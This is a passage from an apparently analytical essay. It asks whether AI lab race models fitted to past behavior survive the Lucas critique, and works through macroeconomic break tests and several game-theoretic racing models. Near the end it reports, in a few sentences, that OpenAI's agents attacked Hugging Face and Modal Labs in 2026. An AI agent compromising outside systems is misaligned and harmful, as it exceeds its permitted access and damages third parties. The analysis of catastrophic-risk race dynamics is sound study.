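This result is less damaging to structural models in general than it looks, because the forward-looking models tested were poor ones. Individually, the backward-looking equations explained 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of the variation in output, while the forward-looking equations explained almost none. The break in the simplest forward-looking model came entirely from a shift in the average levels of inflation and output, and the model fitted too badly to show whether its other coefficients had moved. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date instead of fixing one in advance, they also found a moderately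 significant break in the backward-looking model, in 1983. They warned that stability across past shifts does not ensure stability across future ones.

One explanation for the stable coefficients is that the change of policy was too small to move them much. Rudebusch (2002) tested this in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* by building an artificial economy in which the critique was true by construction. People in it looked ahead and understood each policy rule as soon as it took effect. Halfway through each simulated history, Rudebusch switched the central bank from a rule typical of the 1960s and 1970s to one typical of the years after 1979. One pair of rules came from the economist John Taylor's estimates that the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation before 1980 and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch raised both numbers by about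 30 percent because the earlier rule would otherwise have made the artificial economy unstable.

Rudebusch then fitted backward-looking equations to 5,000 simulated histories for each combination of economy and policy change, and ran a standard test for a break. The test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. After a policy change, it found a break in 6 percent of histories in the median case and 15.8 percent at most. The changes in the fitted coefficients were also economically minor. The result depended heavily on how much interest rates affect spending. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that effect, the test found a break in up to 45 percent of histories.

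The tests could also be at fault. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) examined the super-exogeneity test, which checks whether the equation for private behavior stays the same when the equation for policy has changed. The paper used another artificial economy, in which the critique had large effects. In samples as short as those economists usually have, the test failed to detect that the critique applied. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's artificial economy belonged to a type that matches real business cycles poorly, and that its policy rules set the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the postwar period.

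Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a more specific flaw in the usual tests, which assume that the unexplained part of inflation or output is equally variable before and after a change of policy. A shift to a stricter central bank reduces this variability, which violates the assumption and makes the effects of the shift harder to detect. Lubik and Surico simulated the change 20,000 times, with 82 quarters before it and 61 after, and compared the standard test with one that allowed for the change in variability. They repeated the exercise with longer samples and with a milder change of policy.

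| Simulated case | Equation | Breaks found by standard test | Breaks found by corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Main case | Output | 3% | 17% |
| 150 quarters on each side | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| 150 quarters on each side | Output | 3% | 12% |
| Milder change of policy | Inflation | 10% | 23% |
| Milder change of policy | Output | 6% | 16% |

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the equations for inflation and output. The corrected test found breaks in both, which they dated to 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, shortly after a break in the Fed's rule in 1980. This order fits Lucas's account, but the dates alone do not prove that the Fed caused the later breaks.

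Rudebusch disagrees with Lubik and Surico largely because they treat the policy of the 1970s differently. In Lubik and Surico's main case, that policy was so weak that the economy had many possible equilibria, and the change under Volcker left only one. Rudebusch adjusted the early rules in a way that excluded multiple equilibria. In the milder case in the table, the economy has a single equilibrium throughout, and correcting the test makes less difference. This suggests that race models fitted to behavior are most likely to fail when a change removes an equilibrium, as larger stakes can do where both racing and pacing were stable before.

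Together, the studies suggest that the critique probably applied to the American economy around 1980, but that its effect was small enough for careful researchers with decades of data to miss. A quarterly record of AI labs that starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 has only about 16 entries, so finding no break in it is very weak evidence that none occurred.

### "Deep" parameters can drift too

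Macroeconomists responded to Lucas by building models on parameters they expected to stay the same whatever the government did, such as people's patience, their taste for leisure and the technology of production. Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* tests this by refitting a model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which resembles those that many central banks use, on a moving 20-year window of American data from 1948 to 2011. By an informal measure, 29 of the model's 36 parameters drifted. The share of capital in production, which the model treats as a fact of technology, ranged from 0.14 to 0.24, and the response of labor supply to wages from 0.34 to 2.30.

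Hurtado then imagined policymakers of the late 1960s using this model in place of their Phillips curve. With data from 1948 to 1967, they would have concluded that a cut in interest rates raised output about 2.5 times as much as inflation, averaged over three years, which would have been an attractive tradeoff. With data through 1973, after the Fed had loosened policy, they would have put the ratio at 1.4. The slope of a simple Phillips curve fell in a similar way over those years, so policymakers would have got little more warning from the structural model. Much of the change came from parameters that were supposed to be permanent, including how attached people were to their past level of consumption. The model's estimate changed just when policymakers would have relied on it, though Hurtado doesn't claim that policy caused the shift, since much else happened in those years.

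*How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) shows one way this can happen. In many macroeconomic models, a firm can reset its price only at random times, and a fixed parameter sets the odds. The paper lets such parameters drift over 184 quarters of American data, in a model whose households and firms know that they can drift. The estimated time between price changes fell when inflation rose and lengthened when inflation fell. The natural explanation is that firms change prices more often when waiting costs them more. The supposedly deep parameter was therefore partly a decision rule. The paper cautions that the estimates are imprecise and may reflect changes in the size of economic shocks rather than changes in the parameters.

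In another of their examples, the real economy consists of overlapping generations, but an analyst models it as a single household that lives forever. As birth rates change, the analyst's estimate of patience changes too, even though nobody has become more or less patient. A race model that treats a lab as a single decision-maker could go wrong in the same way. If investors care less about safety than researchers do, and the investors gain influence, the model's estimate of the lab's concern for safety will fall even though no individual has changed their mind.

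A race modeler should therefore ask whether each "deep" parameter is a choice that someone makes. For instance, a lab that feared losing a decisive race could shorten the time it spends testing a model before release, even though that time may look like a technical requirement. These findings are not a reason to go back to fitting behavior alone. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez say they are not calling for a return to reduced forms, which have their own problems.

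### What observed choices can reveal

Even if the deep parameters stayed constant, a modeler might be unable to learn their values from behavior. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data might not single out one value for a parameter.

A two-period example shows the difficulty. A lab must decide this year whether to build a data center, and pays the cost at once. Next year there is a chance p that transformative AI becomes possible, in which case a lab that has built wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the data center is worthless, and a lab that has not built gets nothing. The lab values a dollar next year at δ dollars now, so δ measures its patience. It should build whenever:

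δ × p × V > cost

Suppose the records show that the lab builds whenever the cost is below $10 billion and never when it is above. The analyst learns that δpV equals 10, and a million more decisions would reveal nothing else. At least three different labs could have produced these records (amounts are in billions of dollars):

| | Lab P | Lab Q | Lab R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI next year (p) | 10% | 50% | 50% |
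| Prize (V) | 125 | 25 | 50 |
| Patience (δ) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Highest cost it accepts now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| With a subsidy of 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| If arrival next year becomes certain | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| If arrival is certain and immediate | 125 | 25 | 50 |

Lab P and Lab Q have behaved the same way, but for different reasons. Lab P has been holding back because it thought the prize unlikely, and Lab Q because it thought the prize modest. The analyst can forecast the effect of the subsidy exactly without knowing which lab produced the data. But if the lab becomes certain that transformative AI will arrive, the forecasts for the two labs differ by a factor of five.

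The value of coming second creates a similar ambiguity. If a lab that does not build can still expect some of the gains, its choices reveal only the difference in value between first and second place. A prize of 125 with nothing for second place fits Lab P's records as well as a prize of 250 with 125 for second place. If the prize then doubles and the value of second place stays the same, Lab P would pay up to 20 in the first case and up to 30 in the second.

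Economists have worked out how general this problem is for dynamic choice models, in which people choose among a few options over time and each choice affects their later options. John Rust showed in 1994 that observed choices alone cannot separate payoffs from beliefs and patience. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that an analyst can recover the other options' payoffs from the data if the level of patience, the distribution of random influences on choice, and the payoff of one option as a baseline are all known or fixed in advance. Analysts usually handle beliefs by assuming that people expect events to happen as often as they do in the data. That is reasonable for a bus company deciding when to replace engines, because engines fail often enough to count. Transformative AI has never arrived, so its frequency in the data is zero, and a lab that expected it to arrive that often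 would have no reason to race for it.

Separate evidence about beliefs would narrow the possibilities. If the analyst knew that the lab in the example put the chance at 10 percent and had a patience of 0.8, its prize would have to be 125. Such evidence might come from executives' statements or large investments, although investment alone is ambiguous in the same way.

Some forecasts hold without any of this. In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues worked out when every set of payoffs that fits the data leads to the same predicted behavior. Adding a known sum to the payoff of one option, as the subsidy in the example does, usually meets their conditions. Changing how the world evolves from one period to the next usually does not, because people's responses then depend on payoffs that can't be determined from their past choices.

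Approaching a decisive threshold is mostly a change of the second type. It would alter how likely and how near transformative AI seems, and would change the payoffs by amounts nobody knows in advance. Data from before the threshold are therefore not enough to determine how labs would respond, even if their decision process stays the same.

An analyst may still be able to predict the direction of the labs' response, though not its size. For example, if a data center costs $15 billion, none of the three labs would build it today, but all of them would once they were certain that transformative AI was coming. Even the direction could reverse if the evidence that convinces a lab also makes disaster seem more likely, since V might then fall below zero and the lab would not build however little the data center cost.

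### Matching the method to the change

Rudebusch's analysis suggests that a fitted relation may survive a change of regime because the change is small or because behavior depends only weakly on what changed. Both reasons help explain why the critique was hard to detect in macroeconomic data, but neither is likely to apply near a decisive threshold.

In macroeconomics, one institution adjusted its rule. The Fed roughly doubled its response to inflation, while households and firms kept much the same goals, technology and competitors. Much less would stay the same at a decisive threshold. The change would also affect behavior more directly, because a lab weighs the prize itself. By contrast, a change in the Fed's rule affects a shop's prices through interest rates, spending and expectations of inflation, and the effect can weaken at each step.

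Firms also get practice at setting prices. Millions of them do it again and again, so individual mistakes partly average out and a firm that misreads the new regime can correct itself later. A race has only a few labs, so one leader's misjudgment could matter a great deal, and the race may end only once, with no later round in which to learn. The modest effects that macroeconomists found are therefore poor evidence that behavior would change only modestly in a race. They do show that the critique does not make every fitted relation useless, so an analyst should estimate the size of the effect in each case.

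The method should depend on the change in question. If there is no sign of a new regime, a reduced-form model that the analyst refits often is better for forecasting the labs' spending over the next few quarters. To forecast the effect of a tax, a subsidy or a modest rise in chip prices, the analyst should look for past variation that affected labs in the same way, and fit only their response to it. Both forecasts should state the range of conditions in the data, so that readers can tell when events have moved outside it.

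Predicting behavior near the decisive threshold requires a structural model, and part of that model has to come from outside the record of past behavior. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) argues more generally that forecasting the effects of any intervention nobody has experienced requires a structural model with new ingredients. Such a forecast partly reflects the modeler's assumptions, but so does extending a fitted line to the threshold, which assumes that the change in stakes won't affect behavior. The structural model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

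The model should have as few parameters as the question allows, since each extra one could drift or be impossible to identify from the data. It should also reproduce the behavior seen so far, or there will be little reason to take its forecasts seriously. Many combinations of prize, belief and patience will usually reproduce that behavior, so the modeler should solve the model for several that fit equally well but differ as widely as the outside evidence permits. A result that holds for all of them, such as both labs being limited by the supply of chips, deserves more confidence than one that depends on a particular combination.

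## Checking whether data from before the threshold can tell rival futures apart

A modeler can work out what could be learned from more data before collecting them. Two versions of a model may predict the same behavior before the decisive threshold and opposite behavior after it. They are then observationally equivalent until the threshold, so even a perfect record from before it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh suits this check because it can produce either a permanent race or a permanent truce, and its simplest version is easy to solve by hand.

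### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model introduced earlier, firm i's capability A_i grows at a speed the firm chooses, where full speed is 1, and the safety threshold X rises at a slower fixed rate g. D is the more capable firm's capability minus X. Disaster strikes at a rate λ when D is positive and cannot happen otherwise. The safety threshold therefore serves as a decisive threshold, because a disaster that would settle the outcome is possible only above it. The danger depends on the leading firm's position, not its speed, so a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until the threshold catches up.

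Until a disaster, firm i earns exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α larger than β, and it discounts future profit at rate r. Speed has no direct cost.

Under the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing profile, a firm's speed depends on both firms' positions. A firm that is behind always goes at full speed. Two firms that are level go at full speed below the threshold and at speed g when they are at it. If they are slightly above it, they stop and wait for safety to catch up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is ahead chooses its best response to a rival that is catching up, which may mean slowing down to let the rival draw level.

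When two firms stand level at the threshold, their future profits, as a multiple of current profit, are:

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Under pacing, both capabilities grow at rate g, so profits grow at g(α − β) without any danger. Under racing, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard λ reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would.

The main theorem compares λ with two cutoffs:

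- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing profile is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has level firms pacing forever from the threshold.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both profiles are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and no firm could gain in any situation by departing from its rule. If λ varies with D, the theorem replaces it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

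The cutoffs compare the hazard with the profit growth a firm loses by slowing. A firm that slows from full speed to g loses α(1 − g) in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm regains β(1 − g), so its net loss is (α − β)(1 − g). Two firms do better by slowing together when the hazard is larger than this net loss. A leader whose rival will race regardless regains nothing, so it slows only if the hazard is larger than the full α(1 − g).

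Fudenberg and Koh illustrate one of their results with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). Three values of λ give three different outcomes:

| Hazard λ | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
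| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

If one unit of time is ten years, these hazards are 4, 9 and 12 percent a year. Experts' estimates of the danger of advanced AI often differ by much more than these hazards do.

The label "racing only" slightly overstates the result for λ = 0.4. Either firm can secure 0.417 by racing, whatever its rival does, which rules out permanent pacing. But the paper's proof ruling out every other arrangement, including ones in which the firms take turns, applies only when r + λ is above 5, and here it is 3.4.

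### The same data with three different hazards

Imagine that both firms start with a capability of 0 and the safety threshold starts at 0.5. Both profiles call for full speed below the threshold, so the firms reach it at time 1 in every case:

| Hazard and profile | Capability at time 0.5 | Profit at time 0.5 | Capability at time 2, if no disaster | Chance of disaster by time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
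| 0.4, racing | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0.9, racing | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 59% |
| 0.9, pacing | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 1.2, pacing | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 0% |

An error-free record of every speed, capability and profit up to time 1 would be the same in all four rows. An analyst who began by thinking the three hazards equally likely should therefore still think so at time 1. They would put the chance that the firms will race at one third, from λ = 0.4, plus between zero and one third from λ = 0.9, depending on which equilibrium they expect there. The total could be between 33 and 67 percent. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss estimation, so this is an inference from their model.

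The early data are still useful because they can show where the cutoffs are. Profits grow at the rate α − β while both firms race. If one firm is ahead, the logarithm of the ratio of their profits equals (α + β) times the gap between them, so the analyst can combine the two measurements to find α and β separately. If the firms are level throughout, as in the table, the analyst learns only α − β, which gives the lower cutoff but not the upper one. Real labs' profits also differ for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a better sales force, and the analyst can separate these effects from α + β only if the gap changes over time.

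The rate g is observable if someone can measure progress in safety on the same scale as capability, which is hard. An analyst might be able to infer r from the firms' borrowing costs, but not from their speeds, because they would go at full speed at any discount rate the model allows. With a constant hazard, neither cutoff depends on r. So an analyst with good data could know that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and still not know where λ lies relative to them.

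The cutoffs may also change. If AI systems began to do much of the safety research and g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6. A hazard of 0.4 would then allow both profiles, and a hazard of 0.9 would allow only pacing.

Crossing the threshold would not reveal the hazard quickly either. On the ten-year scale, a pair that raced past the threshold would have a 96, 91 or 89 percent chance of surviving the first year, depending on which of the three hazards was the true one. A year without disaster is thus weak evidence that the danger is low, and weaker still if the danger builds up gradually. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and rises in proportion to D, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. After a year of racing past the threshold, this hazard would have reached only 0.32. An analyst who measured it then and assumed it was constant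 would wrongly conclude that pacing could not last.

We can learn so little from the early data partly because speed is free up to a limit, so a firm that slightly prefers to go faster and one that is desperate to do so both go at speed 1. If speed were costly, or if labs could pay to raise the limit, their spending might show the difference. The firms' values would also differ: at the threshold with λ = 0.9, a firm in a pair about to pace is worth 16 percent more than one in a pair about to race, although their past conduct is identical.

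In Gan's model, rival futures are hard to tell apart for a different reason. Its labs could put more than half of their computing power into research but choose not to. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so its early behavior does respond to later danger. But the model is fitted to a single number, the 50 percent share, and has two unknowns, the danger and the advantage of a head start. It can reproduce that share whether the probability of catastrophe at that pace is 75 percent or 25 percent. The fit fails only when the probability is below about 12 percent.

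The two versions lead to different advice. Gan compares racing with a common rule on research shares and divides the extra risk between two causes, the contest to be first and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for others. When the results are averaged over the two orders of removing these causes, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk if catastrophe is 75 percent likely at the 50 percent share, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent likely. A policymaker choosing between sharing the prize and making labs pay for the danger would want to know which version is right, but the research share alone is not enough to tell.

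### Which equilibrium the firms would play

When λ = 0.9, even an analyst who knew every parameter could not predict whether the firms would race or pace. This is a problem of equilibrium selection, which means working out which of several equilibria the players will reach. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and those expectations depend on history, communication and trust.

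Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader at the threshold that is 0.1 ahead of its rival. The leader can slow to speed g until the rival draws level. If the rival then keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing throughout. Their formulas imply that if the rival instead paces once it is level, slowing down is worth 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to pace. A leader who puts that chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent would behave identically until they reached the threshold, where the first would keep racing and the second would slow down.

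Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study trust directly with a different model. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger comes only from further development. A firm isn't sure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, there is one equilibrium in which both stop at once and another in which they race until disaster. Data from a period when both firms wanted to go at full speed anyway would not show how much each trusted the other to be rational.

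Even a period of successful pacing would leave some of these questions open. In the first model, firms could sustain pacing through the pacing profile, in which a firm that edges ahead by accident waits for the other and pacing resumes, or through a "grim trigger", in which any departure from the path, even an accidental one, makes both firms race forever. Firms would behave the same way under either strategy until one of them departed from the path.

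Two firms fully prepared to pace could also race because they learned too late where the threshold was. With λ = 0.9, two level firms following the pacing profile stop and wait only if they are no more than about 0.062 past the threshold, or about seven and a half months of full-speed work on the ten-year scale. Beyond that, waiting for safety to catch up is not worthwhile, so they race.

### Hidden internal models

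So far each firm has been able to see what its rival is doing. But AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A firm learns about its rival's model only when the rival deploys it, which is also when the model starts to affect profits and danger.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then race for a time L before its rival finds out. By that point it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing in response. The value of cheating can be calculated from the time when the faster models begin to reach the market. With λ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, it is approximately:

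0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L)

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as open racing. Its value rises with the lag L and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61, or six years on the ten-year scale. Pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than this. The result is very sensitive to the hazard λ. If λ is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 0.09, or less than eleven months. If λ is below 0.5, pacing cannot last at any lag, and if λ is 1 or more, pacing can last at every lag. Joint racing is also possible at every lag.

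An industry with a lag of one year could therefore sustain pacing if λ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.6. Even an analyst who knows the lag cannot estimate the hazard from behavior below the threshold. The lag also delays the evidence, because an outsider who sees only released models would not notice a switch to racing until a time L after it happened.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside them. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, more transparency can discourage firms from stopping early, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and that equilibrium returns only when detection is very fast.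 The lag model leaves out danger from models in internal use, so it may understate the risk of a secret race.

### A model in which the cost of disaster cancels out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger favors restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous AI system. Two players compete to deploy AGI first. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The payoffs are:

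leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to be first when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when they are set equal, and the value of V above which a player deploys is:

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π)

Tan compares this preemption threshold with a survival threshold, above which the leader's payoff is positive:

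V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

If I = 10, S = 0, π = 0.5 and D = 100, a player deploys when V exceeds the preemption threshold of 10/0.5 = 20, but loses on average unless V exceeds the survival threshold of 60/0.5 = 120. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. At V = 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each player prefers to lead. If D rises to 1,000, the survival threshold becomes 510/0.5 = 1,020 but the preemption threshold stays at 20, so the suicide region widens and players deploy no later.

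The algebra is correct, but the cancellation depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that when a player waits, the rival deploys at the same moment with an equally safe system. Elsewhere in the paper, π rises with the time spent on safety research. By Tan's formula, about a third more research time would raise π from 0.5 to 0.6. If the rival is not ready and would deploy only after that extra time, a player who waits faces a smaller risk of disaster than one who deploys now.

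Tan works out a related case in which a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Disaster then counts as a reason to hurry, since deploying first keeps the more dangerous system off the market. The same formula works in the other direction when the rival's system would be safer. With S = 0, a player deploys if V exceeds (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self, which gives these thresholds when π_self is 0.5:

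| Chance that the rival's system is safe | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Deploys at any value |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 220 |

The middle row is the only one where the severity of a disaster doesn't affect the decision. A difference of ten percentage points in either direction makes it matter, and at D = 1,000 it dominates the decision.

The follower's payoff also holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the player holds back, and suppose both get nothing if neither deploys. At V = 60, deploying now is better only if q is above 60 percent when D = 100, or above 96 percent when D = 1,000. A larger disaster therefore discourages deployment unless the player is nearly sure that the rival will deploy anyway. Counting the chance to deploy a safer system later would make holding back even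 more attractive.

Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default and not something to be deterred. That may describe the last days of a close race, but it assumes part of the model's apparent conclusion. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026, after its agents compromised Hugging Face, is slight evidence against this prediction, though one company's pause does not show what rivals would do if they thought they were close to winning.

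### What happens when perceived danger rises

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country gets AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, the expected harm from loss of control, misuse and war.

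Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by K = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, K is 0.2 × 60 = 12. What the countries do depends on whether c is larger than this:

| Country 1's payoff | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 8 | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerate, c = 8 | 74 | 62 |
| Baseline, c = 20 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate, c = 20 | 62 | 50 |

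When c = 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 62 each, although both would get 70 if they held back. When c = 20, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, because accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

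Tan's cancellation appears in the last column. Once the rival accelerates, both countries lose c whatever Country 1 does, so Country 1 does better by 12 if it accelerates, whether c is 8, 20 or 2,000. Tan's result describes one of the two equilibria in this game. In the other, the loss a disaster would cause keeps both countries careful.

Under these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a K/c chance that its rival will do the same. That chance is 60 percent when c = 20 and 20 percent when c = 60. As the perceived danger rises, a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back, but it always needs some.

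Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn interim returns until it does. Suppose each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and accelerating earns one extra unit per round in the meantime, whatever the rival does. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, both countries accelerate whether c is 8 or 20, because the interim returns dominate. If the chance is 20 percent, they still accelerate when c = 8, but mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when c = 20. With c = 20, the change happens at a chance of about 11 percent. An analyst who watched the countries while AGI seemed remote would see them accelerate for either value of c and could not tell how they would act once it seemed close.

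The number of competitors also matters when there are more than two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry as a whole puts more of its resources into speed when more firms compete. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Firms could therefore keep racing even if a rise in perceived danger gave AGI a negative expected value for all of them.

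Firms race for AGI on both sides of the critical size, which is another reason not to infer what they think of AGI from the fact that they are racing. Carrying over fitted responses is also risky, because giving firms more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few players. An analyst who measured that effect in a small market and applied it to a crowded one would get the direction wrong. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments than Tan is. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too.

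In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, racing stops being an equilibrium once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough. In the earlier example with evenly matched countries, this happens when catastrophe seems more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each country would then pause whatever the other did. When one country has a lead, there can also be a stage in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

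These models disagree about the effect of greater danger mainly because they make different assumptions about how much of the danger one actor can remove alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning, and it would win safely. With the numbers used earlier for evenly matched countries, a unilateral pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent, which justifies pausing if catastrophe seems bad enough. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one country's restraint makes no difference once the other accelerates, so no level of danger would justify it.

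| Model | What one actor can do about the danger alone | What happens as perceived danger rises |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader can remove it until the rival catches up, but a follower cannot reduce it | Racing only, then racing or pacing, then pacing only |
| Tan | Nothing, if the two systems are equally safe | No change in when players deploy |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing, if the rival accelerates | Restraint becomes possible, but racing remains possible too |
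| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Put more of its own resources into safety | Firms may keep racing at an expected loss |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Reduce it slightly by pausing | Racing only, then racing or pausing, then pausing only |

Gan's assumption falls in the middle of this range. When three labs all use the same research share, each contributes a third of the danger. A lab that slows down alone reduces its own third, and its rivals respond by slowing only part of the way.

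Labs' past behavior is weak evidence of which assumption is right, because they have had little chance to show how they respond when one lab removes a catastrophic danger and the others do not. Which assumption is right depends partly on technical facts, such as whether a single misaligned system could cause a global disaster and whether the leading lab's system could stop it. Engineers can investigate those facts before the threshold, even if labs would behave the same way until then whatever the facts turn out to be.

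## Testing whether behavior has already shifted

A modeler who fits a race model to several years of data should check whether labs followed the same decision rules throughout. If the rules changed partway through, the fit will mix old and new behavior and describe neither accurately. A sharp change in what labs do doesn't prove that their rules changed, because the same rule can produce very different behavior under new conditions.

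### A new rule or new conditions

Imagine a cloud company that spends half a dollar on data centers for every dollar of revenue it expects next year. Its revenue has long grown by 20 percent a year, so it spends 0.5 × 1.2, or 60 percent, of its current revenue. An analyst who can't see the company's expectations fits the rule "spend 60 percent of revenue". Spending could then jump for several reasons:

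| | Current revenue | Spending | Share of current revenue | Share of expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% |
| Revenue doubles | 200 | 120 | 60% | 50% |
| Company expects 80% growth | 100 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Company fears losing a decisive race | 100 | 90 | 90% | 75% |

The fitted rule still works if revenue doubles, but it fails if the company expects faster growth, as Lucas warned. In both cases the company decides in the same way as before. It wants more capacity for the same expected revenue only in the last row. An observer can't tell the last two rows apart without measuring what the company expects.

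A test for a shift has four steps:

1. Choose an event that should have changed beliefs, and take its date from the news, before looking at the behavior in question.
2. Fit the decision rule to data from before that date, including the conditions to which it responds.
3. Forecast what the actors would do after that date if they still followed the fitted rule, using the conditions that actually arose.
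4. Compare the forecast with what happened. If the error is no larger than usual, the old rule still works. If it is larger, either the rule has changed or the analyst has left out a condition that moved.

For the cloud company, the forecast is right when revenue doubles (120) but 30 too low in both of the last two rows. The analyst would then look for evidence of expected revenue, such as signed contracts, and rerun the forecast.

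The analyst has to choose the date before running the test, because a search for the most dramatic break will usually find one. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests have about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Economists have stricter tests for dates found by searching, but a break has to be larger to pass them.

July 21, 2026 is a good candidate for the date when perceived danger rose. On that day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts, a second company, Modal Labs. Outsiders had no reason to expect the news that day, but some insiders may have seen the danger coming. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), The New York Times later found that OpenAI executives had dismissed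 internal warnings months earlier. Other changes in belief, such as the growing conviction that AI can do AI research, have no clear date.

### Break tests and super-exogeneity

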